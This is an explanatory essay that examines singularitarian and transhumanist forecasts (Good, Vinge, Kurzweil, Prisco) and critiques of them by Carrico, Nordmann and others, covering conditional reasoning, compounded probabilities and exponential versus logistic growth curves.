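# Reductionism and Hyperbole in Singularitarian and Transhumanist Forecasts: The Criticism, the Evidence and the Standards of Careful Forecasting

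## What do singularitarians and transhumanists forecast?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, usually driven by self-improving machines, becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. A singularitarian expects such a point and, in most uses of the word, works to bring it about or to make it go well. Transhumanism is the broader view that people can and should use technology to exceed the present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. The two groups overlap a good deal, and their best-known writers have forecast superhuman intelligence, greatly extended life and material abundance, often within their readers' lifetimes. Critics say these forecasts reduce minds, bodies and societies to a few measurable quantities and present possibilities as near certainties. The forecasts differ, so whether the critics are right depends partly on which forecast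 they are criticising.

### The history of the word

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled one of his friend's conversations, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He gave the idea one sentence, directly after a worry of von Neumann's that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science, and mentioned no date, mechanism or thinking machines. Later writers often quote the words as von Neumann's own, but they are Ulam's summary.

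The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker. Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He left open whether this would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. In 1965 he gave the argument its standard form (reproduced on the website organism.earth). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

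Vernor Vinge connected the word "singularity" with the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and the idea first bothered him as a novelist. In a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, the earliest citation for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that creating such intelligence would bring history to a turning point that people could no more see past than into "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He thought an author who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

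Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed this into a full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

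The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularise the idea, widened it again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this change to his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each technology helps to build the next. He added that the growth rates stay finite, so the singularity is a nearly vertical stretch of a curve and looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves. In Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the definition centres on merger with machines. The singularity is now the event in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and so multiply their computational power by millions.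 *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic, calls Kurzweil's singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

### Three meanings that pull apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, complained that people were mashing several ideas into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

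The first school, accelerating change, has Kurzweil as its chief advocate. It holds that new technology speeds up the development of further technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision. The second school, the event horizon, is Vinge's. It holds that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart as that mind.

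Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the third school, the intelligence explosion. They argue that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop would behave like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, the process would die out after about ten improvements in all, but if it were 1.1, the process would keep growing until it met some physical limit.

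Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend today's curve for computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict a value for 2099. The event-horizon school denies that anyone can see that far, and the intelligence-explosion school expects progress to depart from the old curve as soon as faster minds take over the work. Kurzweil has partly accepted the first objection. In 2005 he granted that looking past the singularity is hard, but thought people could think abstractly enough to say something meaningful about life after it. In 2024 he wrote that nobody can describe that life with confidence.

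The word's meaning has continued to get looser. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and described it as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Altman's usage is closest to accelerating change. In Vinge's sense, his statement would mean that a greater-than-human intellect already exists.

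### Transhumanism and its three promises

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, using it for the idea that humanity could deliberately transcend itself as a species while remaining human. In 1990 the philosopher Max More gave it roughly its present meaning, a family of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Its official definition describes fundamental improvement of the human condition as possible and desirable, especially through technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities. The definition gives no dates, so a transhumanist may think these changes are centuries away. People can also expect a singularity without wanting to alter their own bodies.

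The other two promises depend most on superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil argued that people are good at recognising patterns, while machines are fast, remember exactly and can copy what they know to one another. A machine with both sets of abilities could redesign itself, and he expected that by the end of this century the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Vinge thought that describing superhuman intelligence in terms of speed and power left something out. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever reach a human insight. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind, and he thought it hard to say anything precise about it.

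Another forecast is greatly extended life. Kurzweil wrote that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguished from living forever. Biotechnology would come first, and then nanobots, robots a few millionths of a metre across, would reverse whatever ageing remained.

The forecast of material abundance comes mainly from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularised molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build products with machines that place molecules precisely. Kurzweil adopted the idea and expected such machines to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. His later forecasts also rely on more familiar tools. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he expects data-driven vertical farming to sharply cut the cost of food by the late 2020s and 3-D printing to end housing shortages.

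Kurzweil uses some of his forecasts to defend others. In 2005, he responded to the worry that radically longer lives would overcrowd the planet and exhaust its resources. He argued that this objection assumes one trend changes while the rest stay fixed, when nanotechnology and strong AI would create wealth on a comparable scale.

### The dated claims

These are the best-known claims that carry a date.

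| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Good in 1965, as quoted by Vinge | An ultraintelligent machine ("more probable than not") | Before 2001 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Supercomputer hardware able to emulate human intelligence | By about 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s |
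| Kurzweil, 2005 | Nanotechnology that can make almost any product | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005, repeated in 2024 | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Direct links between the human neocortex and the cloud | 2030s |
| Kurzweil, 2005, repeated in 2024 | The singularity | About 2045 |

Vinge gave calendar years because he did not want his own thirty-year forecast to be pushed back repeatedly. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results in thirty years. Vinge based his range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

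Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is that a machine will pass a Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. People usually cite 2029 as his date for human-level AI, which is a broader claim. He first gave the date in 1999 and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions of the test. He treats the test as a sign of general ability, arguing that a machine that passed would have to hide how far it exceeded people in most fields, since instant answers to any mathematics problem would give it away.

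Kurzweil based the 2045 date on a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world would spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. At that price, one year's spending would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, equal to his estimate for all human brains. Kurzweil did not call this the singularity, because he judged the expansion of intelligence not yet profound enough. He set the date at 2045 because he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ computations per second by the mid-2040s, which would make a year's production equal to a billion times all human intelligence.

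AI Impacts could find no clear reason why a billionfold margin would bring the great disruption if equality would not. The hardware calculation also leaves out software. Kurzweil argued separately that brain scanning and brain modelling were also improving exponentially and would provide the design of human intelligence in time.

Some singularitarians give no date. The Singularity Institute said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would come. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which faster chips would not solve without new insight.

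### Forecast, scenario and vision

Much of the dispute over this literature depends on whether a given passage is a forecast, a scenario or a vision. A forecast is a claim with a date or a probability attached, such as Vinge's range of years, and anyone can check it by waiting. A scenario is a possible course of events, which its author presents as steps that are consistent with one another, without necessarily claiming that they will happen. A vision is a future presented as desirable, and people argue about whether it should be wanted.

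Vinge usually kept forecasts, scenarios and visions apart. After giving his forecast, he described a scenario in which it was wrong. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would remember a golden age that was also an end of progress. He returned to this scenario in a 2007 talk, listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" His singularity was not a vision in the sense used here either, because he thought the era after it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities.

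Kurzweil mixes the three more freely. In the opening chapter of the 2005 book he recalls a 2003 conference at which James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, expected drugs within fifty years that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied with a narrow forecast of his own, that the drugs would arrive in five to ten years. A few pages earlier he writes that technology will realise essentially all of the magic in the Harry Potter novels, and a few pages later that the universe will fill with our intelligence, which he calls its destiny. He uses "will" in each case, although he does describe travel faster than light as highly speculative.

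A single sentence can combine a forecast, a scenario and a hope. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that if humanity meets the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges ahead, then by 2045 it will transform life on earth profoundly for the better, and that if it fails, its survival is in question. The date is a forecast, the two conditional outcomes form a scenario, and "for the better" expresses a hope. Critics can therefore quote him correctly when they attack the date, as can defenders who point out that the claim is conditional.

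The critics are also a varied group. They include Gordon Moore, the chip pioneer behind Moore's law; the physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil had used; the science journalist John Horgan; and Dale Carrico, who named the genre "superlative futurology". Some dispute the growth curves, some dispute that a mind is a computation, and others object to the politics or the quasi-religious tone. By 2005, Kurzweil had sorted the objections into fourteen kinds, including those based on software, government regulation and theism.

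## What do critics mean by reductionism and hyperbole?

In this debate, reductionism means treating something complex, such as a mind, a body or a society, as if one simpler description or measure captured everything that matters for the forecast. Hyperbole means claiming more certainty, speed or scope than the evidence supports. A forecaster can make either mistake without the other, for example by relying on a crude theory of the mind but giving cautious odds.

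In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a tendency to reductionism joined to a "possibly compensatory hyperbole" (Carrico, 2013). He does not elaborate, but it is easy to see how reductionism can make a huge promise look like a small step. If intelligence is nothing more than computation, then cheap computation will bring plenty of intelligence, and a chart of chip prices can be read as a chart of progress towards superhuman minds.

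### Carrico's critique

Carrico sees transhumanism as an extension of what he calls mainstream futurology, which he finds in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, TED talks and advertisements for anti-ageing cream. In his view, mainstream futurology already simplifies and oversells. Superlative futurology goes further by turning an ordinary public concern into a project of personal transcendence, often with a membership organisation and a few revered figures. He matches each project with an attribute that theologians traditionally give to God.

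| Ordinary concern | Superlative version | Divine attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Network security and usable software | Superintelligence | Omniscience |
| Medical research and access to healthcare | "Supercapacitation", often including superlongevity | Omnipotence |
| General welfare | Superabundance | Omnibenevolence |

*A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007) contains an earlier version, with only superlongevity in the second row, and an additional argument from theology. Theologians have never comfortably reconciled the three attributes. A god who can do anything seemingly cannot know everything in advance, and a perfectly good god who knows of suffering and could end it ought to have ended it. Carrico concluded that people who seek godlike powers are pursuing an incoherent goal.

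Carrico also granted that no technology could deliver literally unlimited powers, which undermines most of his argument. Kurzweil's billionfold margin over all human brains is enormous but finite, so it does not produce paradoxes about omnipotence. The pairing of benevolence with abundance is also loose, since benevolence is a quality of the will and abundance is a matter of supply. Carrico's scheme may well explain what attracts people to these ideas, but it gives no reason to consider any of them more or less probable.

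The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Nick Bostrom co-founded, published a piece in which Carrico summarized his critique in five charges. He wrote that superlative futurology is unrealistic and sensational in ways that disrupt public deliberation about science. His second charge is that it feeds irrational fears and fantasies about human agency. The third is that it lends itself to faith-like groups and identity politics, which he considers psychologically harmful and anti-democratic. The fourth is that it encourages elitist, alarmist, escapist and reductionist attitudes that suit established interests, whatever politics its advocates profess. The fifth is that it shows, in extreme form, the irrationality and authoritarianism he sees in respectable talk of global development and technological progress.

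Only two words in that list, "unrealistic" and "reductionist", bear directly on whether a forecast is true. The rest could apply to a correct forecast. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, their warning might set off a panic, inspire a cult and enrich rocket makers, and still be correct. The political charges matter a great deal to how a society should handle such claims, but they need their own evidence about institutions, money and what believers do.

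### Three reductions

Carrico calls several different moves "reductive," and they are worth separating because a forecast may depend on only one of them.

The most familiar reduction is of the mind to computation. Carrico accuses champions of artificial intelligence of ignoring the intuitive, social, bodily and historical sides of human intelligence, and says a brain is much more like a gland than a computer. Reducing the body to a machine means treating an organism as a device built from a blueprint, whose parts engineers could repair or replace one by one. Reducing society to a trend means extending a curve without accounting for what people would have to do to bring the outcome about. Carrico's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. He calls it a "curious destiny engine" because futurists rely on it to deliver superhuman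 AI whatever the objections.

The forecasts depend on these reductions to very different degrees. A machine could outperform people at every intellectual task even if people are not computations themselves. Repairing aged tissue requires that the body be repairable, but it doesn't require a theory of the mind. Forecasting a date such as 2045 depends on the trend. Mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person from a brain to a computer, needs the reduction of mind to computation and much of the reduction of body to machine, and uploading by 2045 needs all three. Refuting uploading therefore doesn't weaken the case for superhuman AI, nor do impressive AI systems make uploading more coherent.

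Carrico overreaches when he calls trends "retroactive narrative constructions" and doubts that anyone should accept them as an object of analysis. In the same essay, he complains that futurologists shrug off the rising average temperature of the planet, which is itself a trend. His better point is that established disciplines forecast from models of how things behave, while a trend on its own is closer to a story. Climate scientists can explain why the temperature is rising and what would slow it. Anyone who extends a curve for "technology" should offer a similar explanation of what drives it and what would slow it.

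### The exchange with Giulio Prisco

Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist, answered the critique in his "Defense of Superlativity". The two had been arguing for some time. In *Superlative Church*, posted on Carrico's blog in October 2007, Prisco protests that his earlier complaint was about Carrico's insulting tone, not his ideas. He had a point about the tone, since Carrico's reply to the "Defense" includes the words "idiocy" and "insane". But the reply also quotes Prisco's reasoning at length, and that reasoning is clear enough to check line by line.

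Prisco begins by assuming that nothing is supernatural and that science can in principle analyse everything in the universe. He infers that our bodies and minds are very complex machines whose blueprint people could in principle learn, reproduce and improve. He also assumes that he is the information encoded in his brain, because he does not see what else he might be and any other answer seems to him to lead into magic. He concludes that people will someday be able to move him from his brain to a longer-lasting medium, a process called uploading. He expects the technology to work by the end of this century or in the next. As that will probably be too late for him, he has signed up for cryonics, the storage of a dead body or head at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. He argues that cryonics "works in principle" because no soul departs from a frozen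 brain, and that any chance of revival is better than none.

Carrico attacks the first inference. A machine is something that somebody devised, but science can study natural forces, systems and organisms that nobody devised. Prisco's "therefore" depends on the unstated premise that whatever is not supernatural is a machine. Carrico adds that the word "machine" does "stealthy rhetorical work". If the present body is a devised thing, it seems obvious that someone could devise a better one, which is the conclusion Prisco needed to argue for.

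Carrico then asks which information Prisco means. It could be Prisco's memories, his dispositions, the relations among them, or whatever someone would need to build a copy that outsiders could not tell from the original. A technology might capture one of these and lose another. Carrico also doubts that talk of a self "migrating" out of its body makes sense, because information always exists in some material carrier. As for cryonics, the absence of a soul does not show that anyone can revive a frozen brain.

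Carrico is right that the inference fails. Being natural does not make something a machine, and "I don't see what else I might be" is a bad argument when a living body with a history is an obvious candidate. But the conclusion could still be true. Surgeons replace valves in the human heart, although nobody devised it. Prisco could drop the word "machine" and say that a body is a physical system whose behaviour depends on how its parts are arranged. Carrico's objection about devised things would then no longer apply, leaving the empirical question of whether people can learn the arrangement in enough detail to rebuild or improve on it.

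The objection about carriers has a similar gap. Information always needs a carrier, but not necessarily the one it has now. A printed novel, for example, survives being copied to a disk. Neither man settles the much harder question of whether a person would survive such a move. Prisco does establish the modest point that a naturalist cannot dismiss uploading by appealing to a soul, but Carrico, a self-described cheerful atheist, never made that appeal.

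Prisco guessed a century or two for a technology that, he noted, Kurzweil expects within decades and others only after thousands of years. He presented the guess as engineering intuition, which is thin support. Still, the guess is hardly hyperbole, and the charge of reductionism fits him far better.

Cryonics illustrates the gap between what may be possible in principle and what can be done in practice. *Speculative Ethics*, a 2011 review of the field by the bioethicists King, Whitaker and Jones, describes experiments from the 1950s in which Audrey Smith froze hamsters at −5°C for 50 to 70 minutes and revived some of them. A minority then lived for close to a normal hamster lifespan. The method stopped working beyond 70 minutes. Cryonics companies cool bodies below −120°C and hope to turn the tissue glassy, which would avoid the ice crystals that wreck cells. As of that review, nobody could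 do this evenly to a whole human body, as cryonicists freely admitted.

### How a possibility becomes a prediction

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) studied how writers on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement get from "nothing rules this out" to "we had better prepare for it". He blamed the opponents of enhancement as much as its promoters for this move.

Nordmann argues that it is legitimate to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The shortened version is that anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing within some relevant period is complicit in murder. The "if" has been dropped, though nobody has learned anything new about ageing. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". He wrote the shortened version himself, but people are tempted to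 argue this way. He quotes Aubrey de Grey, the best-known campaigner against ageing, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

The "if" can disappear in the middle of a sentence. Nordmann found James Wilsdon, a policy researcher and not a technology enthusiast, writing that enhancement technologies "start moving from the pages of science fiction into the laboratory" and eventually to the market. This wording takes for granted a transition that most ideas in science fiction never make. Writers often confuse physical possibility, which covers whatever the laws of nature allow, with technical possibility, which covers what people can build. Prisco's argument from naturalism establishes physical possibility at most.

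Growth curves do the same with numbers. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, speeds close to natural speech might arrive by 2020. But two points are not enough to establish the rate of progress. A straight line through them gives about 22 letters a minute in 2020, while an exponential curve gives nearly 180,000, roughly two hundred times as fast as anyone talks. The forecast depends almost entirely on which curve the reader assumes, and Nordmann thought that assumption came from Moore's law.

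He also accused Bostrom of shifting the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that might well prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann took him to be inferring "both outcomes are equally likely" from "we are not certain". That reading is uncharitable. Bostrom gave no odds in the passage, and a scenario that confidently leaves out a technology is also a forecast that needs support. Uncertainty about a possibility is a reason to estimate its probability, and neither side is justified in writing as if that had already been done.

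Nordmann contrasts this with the response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without anyone demanding an ethics for life under water.

Mainstream scientists also foreshorten conditionals. King and colleagues apply Nordmann's diagnosis to the geneticist Francis Collins, who in 1999 described a routine medical consultation in 2010. A 23-year-old would take a battery of genetic tests and go home with preventive drugs chosen based on the results. Collins mentioned ethical and practical obstacles, such as misuse of genetic data and untrained doctors. But the decisive obstacle was scientific, because common genetic variants turned out to predict very little about an individual's risk of disease.

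The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. In King and colleagues' reconstruction, Roache argues that some speculative possibilities would be very good or very bad if they came about, and that people ought to find out which, so that they can pursue the good ones and avoid the bad. That takes ethical analysis, so ethicists ought to consider speculative possibilities. If they wait until a technology has arrived, they can only deal with problems that already exist. Roache also did not think low probability was a good enough reason to ignore a possibility. If a child were trapped in a cave, we would be horrified to hear that a rescue was not worth the cost because it would probably fail.

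King and colleagues reply that the argument would require attention to every possibility anyone can imagine, which nobody can manage. In their version of the rescue, several children are in several caves and there are too few rescuers, so the rescuers should first go where they have the best chance. They also reject Roache's use of total antibiotic resistance as an example of a merely future problem, because resistant infections were already killing people. But they concede that attending only to present problems could leave society unprepared for a serious harm, and they settle on weighing speculative possibilities against current ones by size and likelihood.

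This position is sensible, and it leaves Nordmann's logical point intact. Roache shows that a 5% chance of a catastrophe can deserve serious work, but the people doing that work have to keep treating it as a 5% chance. Nordmann's own rule is less convincing. He held that one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation without examining the scenario, for instance by seeing that it underpins research that already has funding. That test relies on the judgment of funders, who have backed plenty of bad ideas and ignored some good ones.

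Two years after his first paper, Nordmann put more weight on checking the claims. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) complained that nobody had much incentive to hold people to their promises about nanotechnology, and asked ethicists to debate the "quality of promises". Two papers from 2025, *Ethics Readiness of Technology* and *From Nano to Quantum*, still use his warning as a reference point for the ethics of new technologies.

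### Counting the ifs

A writer can include every "if" in a forecast and still mislead readers by not pointing out how many there are. For Prisco to wake up in a computer, the cooling must preserve whatever in his brain makes him who he is, and the storage company must stay in business. Someone must then invent a way to scan the brain in enough detail, and someone must turn the scan into a working model. People at that time must choose to run it. The result must also be Prisco rather than a new person with his memories.

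Suppose, for illustration, that each of these six steps has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed. A reader who finds each step plausible can easily end up close to 80% confident in the whole plan.

Alternative routes, by contrast, make an outcome more likely. If three independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has a 26% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74, or about 40%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, so a critic who shows that one of them is hopeless has not ruled out the other three.

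The 60% figure holds only if the three routes are independent. If they share their first three steps and differ only in the last three, the chance of success falls to about 45%. If they share all six, it falls to 26%, the same as for a single route. Forecasters who list many paths to the same future should therefore say what the paths have in common. For example, if all of them assume that a computer can do what a brain does, doubt about that assumption makes every path less likely.

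Critics can also misuse the arithmetic. They can make a forecast look hopeless by splitting it into more steps and giving each the same 80% chance, since twelve such steps leave only 7%. Someone who splits one 80% step into two equally likely steps has to give each about 89%. Later steps also tend to become more likely once earlier ones have succeeded. For example, a society that can scan a whole brain in fine detail probably has powerful computers as well. Counting steps makes a forecast more careful only if the odds for each step come from evidence about that step.

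### The comparison with religion

Carrico's comparison with theology has a basis in what proponents themselves say. At the end of the film *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil is asked whether God exists and answers "not yet". The blog post *super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012) pairs that remark with Prisco's essay "Yes, I am a believer", in which he claims that gods will exist in the future and may be able to affect our present.

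Burdett and Leung, in *The Machine in the Ghost*, find religious overtones in the idea that a person is information. It reminds them of Gnosticism, a family of ancient beliefs that prized spirit over a debased material world. In their view, mind uploading treats the realm of information as a kind of supernatural place, although transhumanists claim to reject the supernatural. This reverses Prisco's argument that anyone who denies being information must believe in magic.

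Still, a belief can resemble a religious one and be true. People prayed for deliverance from plague long before they had vaccines, and the forecast that rising seas will flood coastal cities resembles the story of Noah. A likeness to heaven or the apocalypse is a fair reason to suspect wishful or fearful thinking, because people examine evidence less strictly when they badly want or dread the conclusion. Someone should therefore examine the evidence strictly, and after that the likeness is no longer relevant. The same suspicion applies to a critic who finds the believers ridiculous and would enjoy seeing them fail.

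A more useful test is whether believers will say what would prove them wrong. Vinge did so by describing in detail the world in which his forecast fails. Supporters of cryonics do much worse. King and colleagues point out that they can meet any scientific setback by saying that the bodies will stay in storage until science catches up. No delay, however long, can then count against the claim, and one can see this defect without any theology.

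Religion and exaggeration do not always go together either. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agrees with Carrico that superlative claims are nonsensical and harmful in practice, but denies that transhumanism depends on them. Carrico had suggested that without the superlatives, all that would remain of transhumanism is his own politics of universal healthcare and personal choice. Cannon's dissent is a reason to direct the criticism at particular claims. A transhumanist who gives no dates and promises no immortality may still be wrong, but there is little basis for accusing them of hyperbole.

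### Becker and the TESCREAL argument

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes the critique at book length in *More Everything Forever* (2025). His targets include space colonisation and the ethics of the far future as well as the singularity, and he sees a single ideology of technological salvation behind them. He objects that this ideology reduces every problem to a technological one, suits the business interests of the technology industry, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. The first objection bears on whether the forecasts are true, the second is about motive, and the third is close to Carrico's comparison with religion. The futurist David Wood and the astronomer Milan Ćirković have published replies to the book.

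In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the group to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements' ideals drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. Carrico had made a related charge in 2013, calling transhumanists eugenicists in effect because they would decide for others what counts as an improved human being. He said the same of conservatives who, to protect what they regard as natural, would ban treatments that people want.

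A movement's ugly origins are a good reason to ask who would benefit from a technology and who would decide, but they can't show whether the technology will work. The label can also hide disagreements that matter for the forecasts. For example, it covers both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who disagree about whether anyone can predict when the singularity will happen.

Politics can change the odds that a forecast comes true in one way, by changing what people build. Nordmann noted that the chip industry used Moore's law as a roadmap, which helped make it true. If people who expect superhuman AI control large research budgets, their belief makes it more likely to arrive, provided it is technically possible. Their spending is much stronger evidence of how hard people will try than of whether they will succeed.

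## Do historical growth curves point to a singularity?

Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends on his law of accelerating returns, the idea that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats this trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable and coming soon. Most of the dispute is over how far past growth supports the law's prediction about future growth.

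### From Moore's law to the origin of life

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from Moore's law. He expected the doubling of transistor counts to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He also plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it had been improving since the tabulating machines of the 1890 and 1900 US censuses, long before the first chip.

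Five technologies had sustained the trend in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum, they moved to transistors. Kurzweil calls this kind of switch a paradigm shift, and argues that a succession of S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, adds up to continuing exponential growth. The doubling time for computer speed per dollar also fell, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

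He explains it with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W increases at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help people to design the next ones. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is the definition of exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential. (The solution Kurzweil prints has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, but his assumptions do lead to a true double exponential.)

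The model assumes that a given amount of computing power adds the same amount of useful knowledge however much people already know. If knowledge instead grew at a rate proportional to the square root of V, the feedback would remain, but W would grow only with the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall every year. So whether feedback produces exponential growth depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which researchers have to measure.

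Kurzweil's last step extends the law to "any true evolutionary process". The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and by the year 1000 a major technical change needed only a century or two. He estimated that the rate of such changes now doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. His 2005 book has a chart of milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the decoding of DNA, in which the time between milestones shrinks steadily.

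These steps are not equally well supported. Researchers can count transistors and measure calculations per dollar, but they have no unit for progress. A "year of progress" has meaning only after someone decides which events count and how much weight to give each.

### Two curves that start out the same

In exponential growth, a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its present size. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, its size after t years is

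x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

In logistic growth, which produces an S-curve, the rate is proportional both to the present size and to the share of room left below a ceiling M:

x(t) = M / (1 + (M/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

Here d is the doubling time at the start, when the ceiling hardly matters. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows roughly like this, and so does the share of people who have heard a rumour.

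Start both curves at 1, let them double yearly, and give the logistic curve a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the curves differ by about 3%, less than the error in most historical data. After ten years they differ by a factor of two, and after fifteen by a factor of more than thirty. Someone with only the first five years of data therefore cannot tell which curve is right. They also cannot estimate the ceiling, because raising M from a thousand to a million would change the value in year five only from 31 to 32.

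### No knee, and no infinity

An exponential curve has no "knee" where growth turns from gentle to explosive, though Kurzweil often writes that humanity is approaching one. An exponential grows by the same percentage in every equal interval of time, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount.

The apparent knee in an exponential curve depends on the chart's scale. A plot of yearly doubling over ten years, with 1,024 at the top, seems to take off around year seven. A plot of the same doubling over twenty years, with about a million at the top, seems to take off around year seventeen, and year seven lies flat along the bottom. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, the physicist Theodore Modis (2006) made this point by drawing one exponential at four scales, which moved its apparent knee from time 70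 to time 7.

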